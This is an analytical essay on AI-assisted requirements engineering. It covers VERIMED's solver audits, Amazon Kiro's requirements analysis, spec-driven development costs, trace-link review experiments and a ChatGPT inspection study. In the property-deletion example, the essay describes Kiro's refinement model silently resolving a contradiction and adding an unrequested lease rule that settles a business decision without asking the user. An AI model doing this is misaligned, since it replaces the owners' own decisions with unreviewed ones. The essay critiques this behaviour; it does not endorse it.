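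Leaving the pressure sentence as it is could also lead the solver to accept wrong answers. Hall and Eiers also use the formulas to check a language model's answers to questions about what the machine must do in a given state. The solver accepts an answer unless some state fits the requirements and the question but contradicts the answer. If a question describes a pressure below the lower limit, no state fits both the requirements and the question, so every answer passes, including "no action is needed".

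### Misreadings that all five translations share

The pressure sentence was not among the 12 flagged as ambiguous. All five translations gave the same rule, which the machine cannot guarantee. The sentence had lost its context when it became a separate requirement, so all five started from the same incomplete text. Agreement between samples from one model is weak evidence that a reading is right, because the samples share the model's biases as well as the text. A future model whose samples vary less might also produce fewer flags, even if the requirements are no clearer.

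The list of variables can also cause shared misreadings. If it has only one variable for conductivity, as it probably does here, no translation can distinguish the setting from the measured value. The temperature rules were not flagged as redundant, which suggests that the list has separate variables for the set and the actual temperature. With a single variable, the 40°C maximum would have made the 41°C alarm unreachable. Whoever writes the list settles part of the meaning before the model translates anything. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares formulas from several generators instead of one, and gaps in the vocabulary were its main obstacle to translating laws into logic.

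Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate requirements for three robot scenarios into logical formulas. Of these, 95.8% were grammatically correct, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. The scenarios and the logic differ from VERIMED's, so the rate may not carry over, but the result shows that a formula the software accepts can easily be wrong.

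Hall and Eiers tested their translations by having the model turn the formulas back into English and then into logic again. All 64 of the resulting formulas were equivalent to the originals. On a second set of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 passed at the first attempt and the other nine after one round of correction. This test detects meaning lost in retranslation, but not a misreading of the requirement in the first formula.

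People who translate requirements by hand also make choices without stating them. Mashkoor and Biro (2017), in *Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices*, formalized a version of the 41°C rule in which the machine must disconnect the dialyser "within 60 seconds". Their formula requires less than 60, which excludes exactly 60. They checked that their formulas were consistent, but argued that this could not show whether the requirements were what the stakeholders wanted, so they also ran the model as an interactive simulation that people without training in logic could watch. They report correcting more errors while writing and reviewing the model than through proofs or simulation.

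### Detecting altered requirements

Hall and Eiers also tested whether VERIMED detects errors introduced into a requirement. They made four altered versions of each of the 64 requirements, for example by changing a limit or removing a condition. They based the changes on types of fault in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about dialysis machines. The solver compared each altered formula with the original and found a difference in 249 of 256 cases (97.3%).

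In a second test, the researchers altered each requirement once in ordinary language and ran it through the whole system, which detected 63 of the 64 changes. The one it missed was a wrong value that the variable list could not express. All 64 altered sets passed the consistency audit, including one that reversed the requirement to disconnect the dialyser and sound the alarm when the fluid was too cold. The system detected changes only by comparing each altered requirement with the original.

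The method therefore depends on having a correct original. It could be valuable after a specification has been approved, because it would show an engineer exactly which states a later edit affects. It can't find a value that was wrong from the start, and at Bosch incorrect requirements were the largest class of defects. The solver would report both damaging edits and corrections as differences, and the results don't show how an engineer would tell them apart, because all the alterations in these tests were harmful.

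### Time, size and other devices

The formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so VERIMED can only approximate rules about what happens next, such as the requirement that the pump stops and remains stopped. A formula can require the pump to be off now, but it can't rule out that the pump restarts by itself a minute later.

Hall and Eiers acknowledge this and also say they did not directly measure whether the formulas match the intent of the requirements. They tested only two devices, both of which pump fluid into patients, and do not claim that the results apply to other kinds of device. They warn against using the results in safety-critical applications unless experts review them independently.

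Industrial specifications for medical software are often about ten times as long as the one in this experiment. At the same rate, 640 requirements would produce about 120 ambiguity flags, and someone would have to trace each one to its source.

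## Amazon's Kiro and its two-option questions about conflicting requirements

Amazon's coding tool Kiro is meant to reduce that work by turning each finding into a short question. Kiro uses language models to write requirements from a user's prompt, then a design, a task list and the code. On 12 May 2026 Amazon added an optional step called requirements analysis, which checks the requirements before the design begins. Like VERIMED, the analysis combines a language model with an SMT solver, but the user sees only the questions, not the logic.

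### From first draft to question

Kiro's engineers describe three stages:

1. In refinement, a language model rewrites the draft until it is specific enough to translate. "The system shall support authentication" would become a single true-or-false variable in logic, which gives a solver nothing to work on.
2. In formalization, a model translates each requirement several times and the solver compares the translations, as in VERIMED.
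3. In logical analysis, the solver searches the whole set for conflicts and gaps. It also generates examples of behaviour that the requirements allow or forbid.

Most questions concern a defect, such as a sentence with two readings, two conflicting rules, or a situation that no rule covers. The rest describe an example of behaviour and ask whether the user meant to allow or forbid it. Answer A always keeps the requirement as it is, and answer B changes it in a stated way. A model then rewrites the requirement to match the answer.

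### When Kiro trusts a translation

Kiro does not ask about every disagreement between translations. The solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent, and Kiro measures how widely they are spread over the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. The usual formula, where p is the share of the translations in each group, is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

H is zero when all the translations agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Kiro compares H with a lower and an upper threshold. Amazon calls these configurable but gives no values, so the table assumes 0.5 and 2 for a requirement that the model translates ten times.

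| How the ten translations divide | H | What Kiro does |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 agree | 0 | Uses the translation |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 | Uses the majority translation |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | Asks the user |
| 4, 4 and 2 | 1.52 | Asks the user about the two larger groups |
| 10 different meanings | 3.32 | Uses none of them |

VERIMED would flag the requirement in the second row, whereas Kiro would drop the odd translation without notifying anyone. Kiro's approach avoids an unnecessary question when the odd translation is a mistake. But how often the model chose each reading is weak evidence of what the client meant, and a company with unusual needs may well have meant the rare one.

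In the last row, the engineers assume the model is probably hallucinating and say the sentence needs rewording. A very vague requirement would produce the same spread, and that is the kind of requirement a person most needs to see.

The quality of the translations is hard to judge. The engineers cite a 2024 study by Norheim and colleagues that found weak evidence that language models can formalize requirements. They say their own evaluation was more encouraging for individual criteria, but they publish no figures.

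### Deleting a property

The engineers illustrate refinement with a platform for managing rental property. The user story is that a property owner wants to delete a property in order to remove properties they no longer manage. The model had drafted five acceptance criteria, the specific conditions the software must meet. In shortened form, refinement changed them like this:

| | First draft | After refinement |
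|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the owner starts a deletion, ask for confirmation | Unchanged |
| 2 | When the owner confirms, remove the record | When the owner confirms, mark the record as deleted and hide it from users |
| 3 | After a deletion, show a message and return to the list | Unchanged |
| 4 | Use soft deletion to keep records in the database for audit, hidden from the user interface | Keep deleted records for administrators and auditors, hidden from users |
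| 5 | When someone tries to delete a property from another account, refuse and show an error | Same rule, reworded as an error condition |
| 6 | | If the property has active leases, refuse the deletion and say why |
| 7 | | If the property does not exist, show a "not found" error |
| 8 | | If the owner cancels, stop and go back |

The engineers write that refinement amended all five original criteria, but they list the first and third as unchanged. Refinement therefore amended three criteria and added three.

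In the first draft, criterion 2 removed the record and criterion 4 kept it. The model resolved this contradiction by keeping the record. That was a reasonable guess because criterion 4 included a reason, but the model made it before the user saw any question. The engineers' sample question about this feature is whether "remove the record" means that the record is gone or only hidden. Refinement had already deleted that phrase, so the question could not arise from the refined text. A user who wanted the record erased would have needed that question.

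Criterion 4 also changed, which is easy to miss. The first draft kept records for audit, and the new version also lets administrators access them. If the records include tenants' personal details, someone should deliberately decide whether administrators should have that access.

#### The rule about active leases

Neither the user story nor the first draft mentions leases. Criterion 6 seems sensible because deleting an occupied property could hide the records of people who still live there, but it could also conflict with the story's purpose of letting owners remove properties they no longer manage. When an owner sells an occupied building, the tenants' leases usually continue under the new owner. If the platform still counts those leases as active, the seller can't delete the property.

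The company could instead warn the owner and allow the deletion, or move the leases to the buyer's account. The right choice depends on what the company has promised owners and tenants, and perhaps on how long it must keep lease records. Nobody at the company had made this business decision when the model generated a rule that settled it, written in the same form as the existing rules.

Kiro would probably not ask about criterion 6 either. It never asks the user to approve what refinement added. The solver could generate an example in which an owner tries to delete an occupied property and gets an error. But there are too many examples to show them all, so the user sees only those that another language model judges surprising given the user story. That model is unlikely to flag a rule that another model judged sensible enough to add. The user would have to read the refined list to notice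 criterion 6.

The new criteria also introduce defects. Criterion 2 requires the platform to mark the record as deleted whenever the owner confirms, with no exception for leases, so it conflicts with criterion 6. A programmer would read criterion 6 as an exception to criterion 2, but a solver that took both literally would report a conflict, and the user would get a question with an obvious answer. The phrase "does not exist" in criterion 7 is also now ambiguous, because a deleted property still exists for auditors.

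### Five rules for processing orders

For the logical analysis, the engineers use five rules for an online order system. A backorder is an order held until the goods are back in stock.

| Rule | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | When an order is submitted and the goods are in stock, fulfil it | submitted and in_stock ⇒ fulfilled |
| R2 | When an order is submitted and the goods are out of stock, put it on backorder | submitted and not in_stock ⇒ backordered |
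| R3 | Never put an order on backorder | not backordered |
| R4 | When an order is cancelled, refund it | cancelled ⇒ refunded |
| R5 | While an order is cancelled and refunded, do not fulfil it | cancelled_and_refunded ⇒ not fulfilled |

R2 and R3 conflict when a customer orders an out-of-stock item, because R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it. A shop could satisfy both only by preventing customers from submitting such orders, and then R2 would have no purpose.

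#### Why VERIMED's audits would pass them

The four audits defined in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* would nevertheless report nothing wrong with R2 and R3. For these two rules, every audit would find the state it looks for:

| Audit | State found for R2 | State found for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nobody has submitted an order, and nothing is on backorder | The same state |
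| Vacuousness | An order for goods out of stock | Does not apply, as R3 has no trigger |
| Violatability | An order for goods out of stock that is not on backorder | An order on backorder |
| Redundancy | The same state, which satisfies the other four rules | An order for goods out of stock that is on backorder, which satisfies the other four rules |

The consistency audit misses this conflict because all five rules hold when no order has come in. It would miss the conflict between the retention rules for archived records in the same way. The vacuousness audit covers an order for goods out of stock, but it checks that trigger only against background facts, not against the other rules.

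The redundancy audit might expose the conflict by accident. Suppose a sixth rule requires an email to the customer whenever an order comes in for goods out of stock. No state that satisfies R2 and R3 contains such an order, so VERIMED would flag the email rule as redundant, and the solver would report R2 and R3 as the reason. An engineer who followed that up would find the conflict, but one who just deleted the email rule would remove a harmless requirement and leave the contradiction in place.

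Kiro finds the conflict by using the solver to check whether all five rules can hold while R2's trigger occurs. They can't, and the solver returns R2 and R3 as the smallest set of rules responsible. Checking one trigger at a time would miss the conflict between R1 and R5, which clash only when their triggers occur together, so Kiro also checks pairs of triggers.

| Question put to the solver | R2 and R3 | R1 and R5 |
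|---|---|---|
| Can all five rules hold at once? | Missed | Missed |
| Can they all hold while one chosen trigger occurs? | Found | Missed |
| Can they all hold while two chosen triggers occur together? | Found | Found |

The rules are the same in every row, so whether they count as inconsistent depends on the question. The stricter questions reveal more conflicts, but they also cover more situations. The dialysis requirements had 39 triggers, which make 741 pairs. The solver can check that many quickly, but it can't determine which pairs could occur together in a clinic.

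#### Can a cancelled order come back?

R1 and R5 are an example of this problem. If a cancelled and refunded order is submitted again while the goods are in stock, R1 requires the shop to fulfil it and R5 forbids that. Kiro's engineers describe a customer who resubmits a cancelled order. In many shops this can't happen, because cancellation is final and a customer who changes their mind places a new order with a new number. R1 and R5 are consistent in those shops, so asking about them would waste the user's time. In a shop with a "reorder" button that reopens the old order, the requirements do conflict, and a customer could pay twice and receive nothing.

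The answer also depends on what the variable "submitted" means. The engineers use it for the moment when the order arrives. If a model translated it as "has been submitted at some point", the rules would conflict for every cancelled and refunded order for goods in stock, since customers can only cancel orders they have submitted. The user would then get a question about the rules, even though the mistake was in the translation.

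The solver's last finding is a gap. If no order is being submitted or cancelled, and none is already cancelled and refunded, then none of R1, R2, R4 and R5 applies. The engineers conclude that the specification needs another rule for this case. That may be right for an order stuck halfway through processing, but an order that arrived last month probably needs no rule. The same state let the rules pass VERIMED's consistency audit, and nearly every system has a state like it. Users could therefore see this question often, and the right answer would usually be to keep things as they are.

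### When neither answer is right

"Keep as is" has no clear meaning when a sentence has two readings. In the sample question, answer A is "Keep as-is: the record is gone." This wording presents one reading as the existing rule and the other as a change, which may nudge people towards the first. Answer A would also be the worse choice in the original draft, because criterion 4 requires the platform to keep the record.

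A third answer may be better than both. The company might need to hide the record now and erase it when the audit period ends, particularly if it contains tenants' details. Similarly, if the user gives R3 priority over R2, no rule will cover orders for out-of-stock goods, and someone must still decide whether to reject them or offer a substitute.

Another example comes from Amazon's own publicity, where Mike Miller of AWS (2026) writes in *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest* that a solver can prove that "notify users of all account changes" contradicts "users can opt out of notifications". The two rules conflict only for users who have opted out. Many companies would resolve this by letting users opt out of marketing messages but not security warnings. A question that offers only to keep or change one sentence might not raise that option.

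Amazon has since loosened the two-option format. According to *Analyze Requirements*, Kiro's documentation as of November 2026, users can select a suggested fix, type their own answer, or dismiss the question if the ambiguity is intentional. Users who think of a third answer can now enter it, but someone clicking through a list of questions may not stop to look for one.

Users can also let a language model choose the answers. Kiro's engineers write that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and the answering model has no better access to the user's intentions than the model that wrote the draft. Its choice may often be sensible, but its rewording, like VERIMED's, would remove any sign that the answer had been uncertain.

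#### Questions about situations that can't occur

The engineers acknowledge that the solver can report defects that would arise only in impossible situations, because it lacks facts that people in a field never write down. Kiro has a model propose such facts several times and keeps those that come up often enough. The engineers see better models of each domain as the main opportunity for improvement.

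Kiro may ask a pointless question when it lacks a fact, but a wrong fact can also stop it from asking a necessary one. One of the engineers' examples of unwritten knowledge is that a property cannot have two active owners. That may be true of accounts on their platform, but couples and business partners often own a building together. If Kiro adopted the fact, the solver would rule out cases where one co-owner deletes a property that the other still manages, so Kiro would not ask the user about them. Another example is that a refunded payment cannot be refunded again, which is wrong for a shop that gives partial refunds. Because such facts sound obvious, a model is likely to propose them every time, so counting how often they come up offers little protection.

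An engineer who knows the business could check the list of assumed facts directly. The list would be short compared with the specification, and a wrong entry affects every rule that depends on it. But Kiro doesn't show users the formalization, so they have to infer the assumed facts from its questions.

### Amazon's figures

Amazon's case for the analysis, as Ankit Sharma makes it in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, is that small clarifications at the start can save a lot of implementation time and the cost of running the model. Miller adds that a coding agent given a vague requirement makes an assumption and carries on instead of asking for clarification. Miller also contrasts Kiro's precise questions with vague warnings, which seems fair, since a flag on the word "remove" leaves users to work out what is wrong with it.

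There is little evidence of how quickly users can answer these questions. Kiro's release note, *Parallel Task Execution, Quick Plan, and Requirements Analysis*, promises questions that users "can resolve in seconds", and Miller writes of "15-second clarifications". Neither reports measured answer times or how many questions a typical specification produces. The documentation says the analysis itself takes minutes.

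If 15 seconds per flag were right, the 12 flags on the dialysis requirements would take three minutes, and the 120 expected from a specification ten times as long would take half an hour. Fifteen seconds is probably enough to read a question and click, but deciding what to do about leases could take a conversation with the people who run the business, and tracing the dialysis machine's temperature range meant going back to the source document.

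Amazon is just as vague about how many requirements have defects. Its engineers write that in their own experiments, "most" requirements from a first conversation with Kiro were too vague or abstract to formalize usefully, but they give no count and don't describe the specifications. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Larbi and colleagues in which making clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory reduced the share of programming tasks that models solved at the first attempt by 20 to 40%. This shows that such defects do harm, but not how common they are, because the researchers introduced them.

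### What practitioners found when they reviewed specifications

In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes using Kiro before it had the analysis. Asked to fix a small bug, Kiro turned it into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story called for a function to handle edge cases "gracefully", the kind of wording that refinement would now replace. But refinement could make a document like this even longer, since it turned five criteria into eight in the property example.

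GitHub's Spec Kit, a similar tool, produced many more files, which Böckeler found repetitive and tedious. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she concluded. She also saw the coding agent disregard what the files contained. In one case it mistook notes about existing code for instructions and wrote the same code again, so a sound requirement doesn't guarantee that the program will follow it.

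Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) puts numbers on the burden. A developer at the consultancy removed a feature from a hobby app for go-kart racing and rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two parts:

| | With Spec Kit | With short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | About 990 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Specification and planning text | About 4,800 lines | None |
| Time spent reviewing | About 5.5 hours | 15 minutes, plus 9 minutes of testing and small fixes |

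The comparison makes specifications in general look worse than it should. The developer spent two of the hours on planning documents that may not have needed review, and only 15 minutes on the first part's requirements. The developer had also built the feature before and knew what it should do, so there was little ambiguity to uncover. The test shows how long it takes to read everything, but it could not show much of the benefit.

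For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven development tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and 266 software projects. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with a specification but that planning and review took more effort. Many wrote specifications only for some work, mainly new features. The findings on benefits and drawbacks are based on what people said, because the project files do not record effort. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individual developers may benefit mostly from clarifying what they want before they hand over the work. That supports Amazon's case for asking questions early, which doesn't require anyone to read thousands of lines.

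Amazon's documentation accepts part of Böckeler's criticism. It advises users to skip the analysis for small or well-understood features and recommends it for complex ones and for fields such as health care and finance. It also recommends the analysis after Kiro's quick mode, which generates the requirements, design and tasks in one pass without waiting for approval. Relying on the analysis there is riskier, because a user who only answers the questions would review only the issues the tool raised. A rule like the one about active leases would go into the code without review.

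Later reviewers might not catch it either. In InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), five experienced reviewers each checked two small banking programs written by language models, one with an approved specification and one without. They found about half of the real defects either way (52.5% with the specification and 51.8% without), but took 48 minutes with it and 27 without. The specification did let them tie 81% of their findings to a particular rule, whereas without one they often could not tell whether a behaviour was intended.

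The test was small, with five reviewers and two programs, but the difference in what reviewers could say about a defect follows from the set-up and would probably recur. The set-up also makes reviewers rely on the rules being right. Someone checking the property platform against its refined criteria would see it refuse to delete an occupied building, see that this matches criterion 6, and pass the code as correct.

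## Analysts correcting automatically generated trace links

A reviewer who checks a program against its specification needs to know which rule each part of the program is meant to fulfil. A **trace link** records this by connecting a requirement to the design element, test or lower-level requirement that fulfils or checks it. In the earlier archiving example, the rule about removed records would link to a test that removes a record and looks for it in the archive. If the client changes the rule, the link shows which test to change. A requirement without links may be one that nobody has built or tested.

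Tools propose trace links because finding them by hand is slow. Kong (2012) points out in *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods* that a project with 100 high-level and 200 low-level requirements has 20,000 possible pairs, and only a small share of them are related. The older tools score each pair by the words the two texts share, with more weight on rare words, and list the highest-scoring pairs first. A test of how the archive screen displays a record would score well against the archiving rule without checking that rule.

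The lists therefore contain false links. Dekhtyar and Hayes (2018) say in *Automating Requirements Traceability* that an analyst must validate links used to help verify a safety-critical system. Their research group has tested how well people do this. The researchers knew how accurate each list was before and after review, so they could measure the effect of the review.

### What students did with good and poor lists

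Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and Hayes published the first experiment in 2010, with 26 students. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) reported results from 84 software engineering students at two American universities. Each student had about an hour to correct a list of proposed links between 32 requirements and 17 tests for ChangeStyle, a Java code formatter. The researchers had agreed that 23 of the 544 possible pairs were true links. They chose the accuracy of each starting list and counted a score above 50% as high.

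| Starting list | Students | Recall before and after | Precision before and after | F2 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall, low precision | 10 | 31% → 65% | 26% → 64% | 29% → 64% |
| High recall, low precision | 26 | 72% → 61% | 32% → 53% | 51% → 58% |
| Low recall, high precision | 14 | 29% → 53% | 76% → 61% | 40% → 51% |
| High recall, high precision | 34 | 72% → 64% | 75% → 73% | 72% → 65% |

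The "before" figures are recalculated from the average results and average changes. Students who received the worst lists more than doubled both recall and precision. Those who received the best lists lowered both, so on average these lists were more accurate before review. No student returned a fully correct list, although each of the 23 links was found by at least one student.

*Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010), a thesis on 33 of these students, describes their corrected lists as converging on a "hot spot". Students who started with the worst lists finished with 65% recall, and those who started with the best finished with 64%. Students with good starting lists did finish with higher precision, 73% compared with 64%.

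Berry's argument favours the lists with high recall and low precision, on the grounds that a false alarm is easy to dismiss. The students dismissed many false links, but they also dismissed true ones, and recall fell by 11 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the tool passes Berry's test, because nobody searched for links without a list. The students with the worst lists came closest to working unaided, and their final recall was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

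### How one good list got worse

Thirteen of the students used a program that logged every action. One of them, labelled UserD in Kong's dissertation, received a list of 18 links and returned 33:

| | Received | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Links on the list | 18 | 33 |
| True links | 16 | 12 |
| False links | 2 | 21 |
| True links missing (of 23) | 7 | 11 |
| Precision | 16 ÷ 18 = 89% | 12 ÷ 33 = 36% |
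| Recall | 16 ÷ 23 = 70% | 12 ÷ 23 = 52% |
| F2 | 73% | 48% |

The 21 false links are only 4% of the 521 pairs that had no true link, but there were so few true links to find that the false ones still made up most of the list.

About 20 minutes into the task, the log shows UserD accepting 14 false links within about six minutes. Eleven of the 12 true links came later. Several other students also made most of their mistakes early and then made a run of correct decisions, so a practice round on the same project might have helped.

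A student could also make a good list worse by removing true links. UserF received 28 links, 20 of them true, and returned 15, of which 14 were true. Precision rose from 71% to 93%, but recall fell from 87% to 61%. Eight of the 13 students started with an F2 above 70%, and five of them lowered it while three raised it. All five who started below 60% improved their lists.

### Links that reviewers never reached

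Kong then gave 44 students lists that contained every true link. One project, a set of tools for web archive files, had 1,535 proposed links, of which 55 were true. The other, a control system for unmanned aircraft, had 4,621, of which 81 were true. The students viewed 79% of the true links and accepted 77% of those, so recall was 61%. Precision was 54%.

Many of the missed links were far down the list for a requirement that had several links. Kong suggests that students stopped once they had found a lower-level requirement that seemed to satisfy the one they were checking. Two students who always stopped at the first good link finished in 15 minutes on average, with a recall of 22%.

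| Links viewed per requirement | Students | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 11 | 46% | 72% |
| 10 to 20 | 26 | 67% | 51% |
| More than 20 | 7 | 60% | 38% |

Precision fell as students read further, because they accepted some of the false links they saw. Even with a tool that had perfect recall, the final list missed four in ten true links. A team that chooses a tool for its recall also has to consider how much of the output its reviewers will read.

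### Slow decisions and second thoughts

In *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018) found from the 13 logs that analysts tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed a decision. Chitre and colleagues suspect that people may judge links better by quick intuition than by slow deliberation.

The logs support the first warning only in part. About a quarter of the decisions on true links took 30 seconds or more, and three quarters of those were correct. Across all logged decisions, the students accepted true links 220 times and rejected them 23 times, so the quick decisions must have been right roughly 95% of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that hard links take longer and also produce more mistakes, in which case hurrying would not help.

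The evidence on reversals is even weaker. Kong's chart of the 23 true links shows ten cases in which a student reversed a decision, eight of which ended with the correct answer. The chart leaves out false links, where students may have made harmful reversals.

Chitre and colleagues also tried to discourage both behaviours. In a pilot with 14 students, nine used a version of the program that showed a pop-up warning when they took too long or tried to change a decision, and five used the ordinary version. Average recall was 96% with the warnings and 78% without, and precision was 16% and 8%. The students with warnings took 82 minutes, seven more than the others.

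These figures are hard to interpret. The two groups started out the same size, but many more students without warnings failed to finish. All the students started from the same list, and those without warnings are reported to have gained slightly more true links (1.6 compared with 1.2), which doesn't fit their lower final recall. More than four fifths of the links each group returned were false, so neither group had done much to clean up the list. Chitre and colleagues did not record how often a warning appeared or what the student did next, and they present the pilot as preliminary.

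### Why reviewers might make a good list worse

The pattern resembles regression to the mean, in which extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This usually happens when researchers select people or items for unusually high or low scores that were partly luck. Here the researchers set the accuracy of the lists themselves, so luck played no part in the starting scores.

A related effect probably explains much of the result. If students had ignored the list and always reached 65% recall on their own judgement, lists that started at 31% would have gained 34 points and lists that started at 72% would have lost seven. The experiment found exactly these changes. Dekhtyar and colleagues report that starting accuracy is the best predictor of how much a list changes, but this would be true even if the starting list had no influence on the students. The result therefore suggests that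 review lowers accuracy when the tool is better at the task than the reviewer, but it doesn't show that a good list makes people careless.

Students may also have felt they ought to change something, since a request to correct a list implies that it contains errors. Fourteen students said afterwards they had checked all or nearly all of the proposed links, and their recall fell by 24 points on average, to 45%. Those who reported less checking ended with 65% recall. But the 14 mostly started with high-recall lists, so their recall had further to fall. Telling some students that their list was nearly right, and telling others nothing, would be a better test of this explanation.

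The reviewers were students, who presumably had no part in writing the documents. The researchers chose ChangeStyle because its subject is easy to understand, so a lack of technical background is probably not the main problem. But an engineer who wrote a test already knows which requirement it was for, and would probably damage a good list much less. That engineer may not be the one who reviews the list, though, since independent analysts often do the tracing for safety-critical systems after they are built.

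Dekhtyar and colleagues cite earlier research in which students made small judgements about as well as professionals did. In their own experiment, experience in software engineering or tracing made no measurable difference, although the range of experience among students is narrow. *Students vs. Professionals in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (2014) was designed to compare the two groups because nobody had yet studied how they might differ. In Kong's experiment with long lists, most of the graduate students had worked in industry. On the web archive project, the graduate students had a precision of 63% and a recall of 56%, compared with 46% and 65% for undergraduates. Experience may therefore have made reviewers stricter without helping them find more correct links.

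The reference list could be wrong too. Kong found that some pairs caused a great deal of hesitation, and calls them "gray links" because it is debatable whether they belong. Where a student and the researchers disagreed about such a pair, the student may have been right. These disagreements could explain some of the lost accuracy, but hardly UserD's 21 false links.

### Language models as tracing tools

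Newer tools ask a language model whether each pair of texts is linked. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) developed prompts for this task using documents that link an aerospace system's requirements to its design. At first the model, GPT-4o mini, treated almost any relationship as a link. It became more selective once the prompt asked whether the design element "directly" fulfils the requirement. Recall rose when the prompt told the model to act as a tracing expert and identified the system as an aerospace one.

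Recall was 78% and precision 49% on the data used to choose the prompt, compared with 59% and 52% on data kept aside for testing. When examples were added to the prompt, recall ranged from 50% to 69%, depending on which examples the researchers picked. Alturayeif and colleagues recommend that analysts review the generated trace links.

The eight models in that study date from 2024, so current ones probably do better. Their unreviewed output was already about as accurate as the lists Kong's students returned after review (61% recall and 54% precision), although the documents were different. If current models produce much better lists, their output may resemble the good lists students made worse. An engineer who knows the project might still improve them, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people correct trace links proposed by a language model.

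The older experiment has had little follow-up. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Chitre and others announced plans to repeat it. By 2018 they had collected more than 80 new logs but had not finished analysing them. Recent studies tend to use people to judge the tool. Dąbrowski and colleagues, for instance, asked models to link the goals of the Rust programming language project to online discussions, and human assessors decided which links were right. That design measures the models' accuracy but assumes that the assessors are accurate.

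### Do the results apply to ambiguity flags?

Reviewing ambiguity flags is similar. A person accepts or rejects each item on a list produced by a tool, and the list misses some defects. Many of the checkers tested on requirements also have higher recall than precision. In the tracing experiment, reviewing such lists cut recall from 72% to 61%, a relative loss of about 15%. That is close to the loss in the first section's example, where the reviewer wrongly dismissed two of the 15 real defects that the tool had flagged. The students could also search for links missing from their lists, whereas someone who reads only flagged requirements cannot find defects in the others.

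Wrong rejections may be more common with ambiguity flags than with trace links. A student who rejects a true link has compared two texts, but a reader who notices only one meaning of a sentence has no reason to hesitate before rejecting the flag. That decision could be quick and confident, so a warning about slow decisions would not catch it.

Accepting a false flag can also do more harm than accepting a false link, because it can lead someone to reword a sound requirement, while a false link leaves both texts unchanged. Rewording changed the meaning of several dialysis rules.

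However, a good reviewer of ambiguity flags has knowledge that the students lacked. An engineer on the project is one of the people whose reading determines whether an ambiguity is harmful. But a programmer or tester who reads the sentence differently may not be in the review.

Kong suggests letting analysts mark doubtful links separately instead of forcing a yes or no. This would suit ambiguity flags even better, because the reviewer can ask the client what a doubtful sentence was supposed to mean.

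## An experiment on inspecting requirements with and without ChatGPT

The students in the tracing experiments had to correct a list that a tool had already made, and they often made good lists worse. An engineer who can consult a chatbot while inspecting a document has more freedom, because the chatbot answers only when asked. Broccia and colleagues tested this approach in May 2025 with 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence. The students found defects slightly less accurately with ChatGPT than without it.

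### Two games and nine types of smell

Each student inspected requirements for two video games, a week apart. The first document, for Arkanoid, had 40 requirements, 21 of them with a smell. The second, for Snake, had 39, of which 19 had a smell. The researchers extended two existing documents and planted extra smells to cover nine types:

| What the smell lies in | Types |
|---|---|
| Word choice | Subjective language, optional parts ("if possible"), weak verbs ("may") |
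| Grammar | Vague pronouns, passives that hide who acts, negative phrases |
| Meaning | Contradictions, conflicting numbers, other ambiguities |

The students attended a lesson on inspection and on writing prompts. They then worked from a sheet of definitions and examples, ticked the type of any smell they found, and marked it harmful or harmless. In the Snake document, the rule that the snake must not collide with the sides of the board contains a negative phrase, which is harmless because nobody would misread it. The rule that the snake grows by one block whenever it eats contains a harmful smell because it conflicts with a number in another requirement.

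Seventeen students worked without ChatGPT in the first session and with it in the second. The other 17 did the reverse. Each student did both because, in groups this small, a few skilled students could produce a difference as large as the one the researchers wanted to measure. Half the students started with ChatGPT because, if everyone had started without it, gains from practice would have looked like gains from the tool.

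All the students inspected Arkanoid first, so better scores in the second session could come from practice or from an easier document. The fixed order doesn't distort the comparison with and without ChatGPT, because half the students had it in each session.

### Lower detection scores in the same time

Detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT. The researchers averaged F1 scores over the types of smell, so a rare type counted as much as a common one. With about 20 smells spread over nine types, some types probably appeared only once in a document. A student who misses the only example of a type lowers their average by about 11 points. If the 8% means points on a 100-point scale, as it seems to, the drop is smaller than the effect of one such miss per student.

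The evidence for the loss is also uncertain. Broccia and colleagues calculated a 95% credible interval for each average, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if their statistical model is right. The intervals for detection with and without ChatGPT overlap, so the true loss may be close to zero. They interpret a similar overlap in the inspection times as a sign of no effect, yet their abstract states that ChatGPT lowers detection accuracy.

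The overlap between the two intervals doesn't rule out a loss from using ChatGPT, because uncertainty about the students' general level widens both intervals but mostly cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. The paper doesn't give an interval for the difference itself, which would be a better test. The experiment is fair evidence that ChatGPT did not help these students, and weaker evidence that it harmed them.

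The published results also don't show whether students with ChatGPT missed more smells or wrongly flagged more requirements, since an F1 score combines both kinds of error. The difference matters to a team because reading more carefully would help with missed smells but not with false flags.

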